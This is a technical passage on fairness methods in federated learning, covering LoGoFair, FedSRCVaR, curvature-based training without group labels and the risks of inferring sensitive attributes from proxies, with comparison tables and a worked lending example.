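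In the two-branch bank, men and women each make up half of the records, so $\lambda = 0.1$ gives a threshold of 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women at both branches. If these thresholds favour women at branch A, the branch can set $\mu_A = -0.01$, which lowers its threshold for men to 0.59 and raises its threshold for women to 0.50. The women's threshold moves nine times as far because branch A has nine times as many men as women, so moving the women's threshold changes fewer decisions.

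After ordinary training, the server sends $\lambda$ to the clients. Each client adjusts its own $\mu_c$, calculates how $\lambda$ should change to fit its records, and returns only that change. The server adds up the changes and starts the next round. In the experiments, the results settled within ten rounds.

This requires clients to share some information about groups. Each client reports its group counts once, and the change in $\lambda$ it returns depends on the gap between groups in its own data. The paper treats sharing $\lambda$ as safe, but a client's change could reveal which group it favours. The server needs only the sums, so secure aggregation can hide each client's numbers.

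The researchers compared the method with FairFed and FedFB in federations of five clients. The table shows the statistical parity gap on the Adult dataset for the most uneven division of the data.

| Method | Accuracy | Largest local gap | Global gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 83.8% | 0.192 | 0.176 |
| FairFed | 80.8% | 0.142 | 0.096 |
| FedFB | 81.6% | 0.117 | 0.077 |
| LoGoFair | 82.1% | 0.049 | 0.020 |

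LoGoFair also had smaller gaps than both methods on Brazilian examination records, with race as the attribute, and on celebrity photographs. On this evidence, correcting a model after training can do better than using the attribute during joint training. We would expect some advantage, because Lipton and colleagues proved that separate thresholds are the most accurate way to equalise approval rates.

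The local gap of 0.049 was well above the researchers' limit of 0.01. With both limits set to zero, it was still 0.044. The clients set their thresholds on one sample of records and the researchers measured the gaps on another, and the sampling error is largest for small groups. The test was also fairly easy in one way, because the researchers varied each group's share between clients but did not deliberately vary how often people at each client had the favourable label. Local and global fairness conflict most when both vary, as in the two-branch bank.

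### Protecting the people with the highest loss

Correcting disparity after training still requires each client to hold the sensitive attribute. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz et al., 2019) suggested that when the attribute is unavailable, fairness might instead mean equal access to effective models.

Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups*, turn this idea into a training method called FedSRCVaR. The developer chooses a share $\rho$ of the records, say 10%, and training concentrates on whichever 10% have the highest prediction error, or loss, in the whole federation. The clients minimise

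$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left\{ (1-\epsilon)\left[c + \frac{1}{\rho}\max(0,\ \ell_i - c)\right] + \epsilon\,\ell_i \right\}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on record $i$ and $c$ is a cut-off that separates the worst-served records from the rest. The number $\epsilon$, unrelated to differential privacy, sets how much the other records count. One round works as follows:

1. The server sends out the model and the cut-off.
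2. Each client adjusts the model, giving far more weight to records above the cut-off. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, such a record has a weight of 9.91, and any other record has a weight of 0.01.
3. The client raises the cut-off if more than a share $\rho$ of its records are above it, and lowers it if fewer are.
4. The server averages the models and the cut-offs.

The actual algorithm uses a smoothed version of the formula, so the change at the cut-off is gradual. All clients share the same cut-off, so a hospital whose patients the model serves badly can have more than 10% of its records above it.

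The method limits the average loss of any group that makes up at least a share $\rho$ of the data, including groups that nobody thought of during training. This is an advantage over correcting for race, which may not help people the model serves badly for another reason.

Papadaki and colleagues compared their method with FedMinMax, which uses the attribute to reduce the loss for the worst-served racial group. The task was to predict employment from American census records, with separate clients for Black people, White people and everyone else. The table shows the average loss among the worst-served people, with $\rho$ set to match each row.

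| People compared | FedAvg | FedMinMax | FedSRCVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10% with the highest loss | 1.768 | 1.593 | 0.713 |
| The 30% with the highest loss | 1.037 | 1.176 | 0.695 |

The loss on a record is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance of employment has a loss of 0.693 on every record. For the worst-served people, FedSRCVaR's predictions were therefore about as informative as a coin toss, which is better than being confidently wrong but still a modest result.

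The table also does not show whether the method matched FedMinMax at FedMinMax's own task, because it compares results for the people with the highest loss rather than for racial groups.

### Flattening the loss

*Fairness Without Demographics in Human-Centered Federated Learning* (Roy, Sharma and Salekin, 2024) instead relies on how sensitive a trained model is to small changes in its parameters. The model is at a "sharp" minimum if a small change raises the loss a lot, and at a "flat" one if the loss hardly changes. The standard measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This eigenvalue is the loss's greatest curvature in any direction.

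Earlier research had linked high curvature to predictions close to the boundary between two answers. If the curvature is higher for one group, the model's predictions for that group are less secure. The method lowers the curvature for everyone, in the expectation that differences between groups will shrink as well:

1. Each client minimises a combination of its ordinary loss and the largest eigenvalue for the records that it classifies correctly.
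2. It tests the model on records kept out of training, and sends the server the model, its loss and its largest eigenvalue.
3. The server averages the models, giving more weight to clients with a low loss and a low eigenvalue.
4. After the first fifth of the rounds, the server also averages the shared models from different rounds, which tends to produce flatter minima.

Roy and colleagues compared this with two methods that use the sensitive attribute, on sensor data. One penalised violations of equalised odds during local training, and the other was *FairBatch*. The table shows the equal opportunity gap between men and women.

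| Task and number of participants | FedAvg | Penalty | *FairBatch* | Curvature method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures from Wi-Fi signals, 16 | 0.414 | 0.373 | 0.389 | 0.346 |
| Stress from a wearable sensor, 48 | 0.342 | 0.257 | 0.263 | 0.259 |
| Physical activity, 18 | 0.463 | 0.418 | 0.376 | 0.402 |

The curvature method had the smallest gap on one task, nearly tied for the smallest on another, and ranked between the other methods on the third. It therefore roughly matched attribute-aware training on these tasks, but none of the methods came close to parity. On the gesture data, it also lowered accuracy from 87.1% to 82.9%. With as few as 16 participants, one person whose gestures are hard to recognise can account for much of a gap between men and women.

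On the activity data, a general technique for flattening the loss, with no fairness component, reduced the gap to 0.414. The additional steps reduced it only slightly further, to 0.402.

The method may be most useful on phones, where local corrections that use the attribute have no second group to compare. When some clients in the gesture data held only one person's records, the gap fell from 0.420 to 0.388, with almost no loss of accuracy. *CurvFed* (Sharma, Roy and Salekin, 2024), a later version of the work, replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which measures curvature similarly and is faster to compute on small devices.

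Sharma and colleagues point out that some causes of bias don't appear on any list of sensitive attributes. For example, building materials affect how well Wi-Fi signals can detect movement, but few datasets record whether someone lives in a concrete building.

### Who benefits when there are no labels

Helping the people with the highest loss does not necessarily help the group of concern. In the employment data, the 30% whom FedSRCVaR served worst were 61% White and 5% Black, nearly the same shares as in the population, so concentrating on them gives Black people no particular help. Black people also made up only 4.8% of the test data, so with $\rho = 0.1$ the method's guarantee does not cover them as a group. A smaller $\rho$ would cover them, but it pushes the model further toward giving everyone the same uninformative prediction.

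The loss is also a poor guide if the labels reflect prejudice. Suppose loan officers refused creditworthy women, and the model learned to refuse them too. Its predictions match the labels, so the loss for these women is low. A method that targets high losses will instead pick out people whose outcomes are hard to predict or whose records contain mistakes.

The curvature method could disadvantage the people whom FedSRCVaR tries to protect, because the curvature method's server gives less weight to clients with a high loss. If a clinic's patients are unlike everyone else's and the model makes poor predictions for them, the clinic will have less influence on the shared model. The effect is limited, since the formula never gives one client more than about 2.7 times the weight of another.

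Even if joint training does not use the sensitive attribute, a federation still needs it for a sample of people to check whether the disparity between groups has shrunk. Roy and colleagues knew that their method had narrowed the gap only because they had recorded each participant's sex. A federation without this information would have had to choose the method's settings by accuracy alone.

### Inferring the attribute

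Some organisations guess the missing attribute from a proxy, such as a surname or address, and then use an ordinary fairness method. Errors in these guesses can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is.

Suppose a bank has 800 applicants from the ethnic majority and 200 from a minority. Of the majority applicants, 740 live in the north of the town and 60 in the south. Of the minority applicants, 80 live in the north and 120 in the south. The bank counts everyone in the south as a minority applicant and everyone in the north as a majority applicant. For two policies, the table compares the true statistical parity difference with the one the bank would measure.

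| Lending policy | True difference | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| Approves 70% of the majority and 50% of the minority, wherever they live | −0.20 | −0.11 |
| Approves 70% in the north and 40% in the south, whatever their ethnicity | −0.16 | −0.30 |

The proxy misclassifies the same people under both policies. Under the first, its errors mix the two groups and lower the measured disparity by almost half. Under the second, the proxy nearly doubles the measured disparity because it leaves out the minority applicants in the north, who do as well as their neighbours.

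If the bank knows how often the proxy is wrong, it can correct the first figure, but the same correction would make the second figure worse. To find out which case applies, the bank needs the true ethnicity of at least some applicants in each part of town. In a federation, each client would have to do this separately, since a postcode that indicates ethnicity in one city may not do so in another.

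Inferring the attribute is itself also an intrusion. When a person leaves the question about ethnicity blank, the client guesses the answer, usually without the person knowing or being able to correct it. The client is in effect carrying out an attribute inference attack on its own customers. Stored guesses carry the same risks of theft and misuse as real answers, and even a wrong guess can lead to discrimination. The European restrictions on asking for the attribute also apply to guessing it.

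If a client has a lawful basis to infer the attribute, it can reduce the harm by using its guesses only to calculate totals and deleting the guesses immediately afterward. But asking people to volunteer the attribute is usually better, because they can refuse and their answers are more accurate.

### What each option gives up

| Option | Use of the attribute | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Local thresholds or random changes | By each client, after training and for every prediction | Control of the global gap, and often accuracy |
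| Retraining the last layer locally | By each client, after training only | Control of the global gap, and a dependable reduction in the local one |
| LoGoFair | By each client, after training and for every prediction | Complete separation, since clients share some group information |
| Training without group labels | Only to check the result | Control over which group benefits |
| Inference | Guesses replace it | Reliable measurement, and people's choice not to disclose |

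Correction after training is a serious alternative to attribute-aware joint training when clients hold the attribute and are allowed to use it for predictions. Local thresholds are enough if only local fairness matters, but a global target requires coordination like LoGoFair's. Training without attribute labels is a weaker substitute, best suited to phones and to causes of bias that nobody has recorded. A bank could not use it to show that it treats ethnic groups equally, because the method never identifies those groups.
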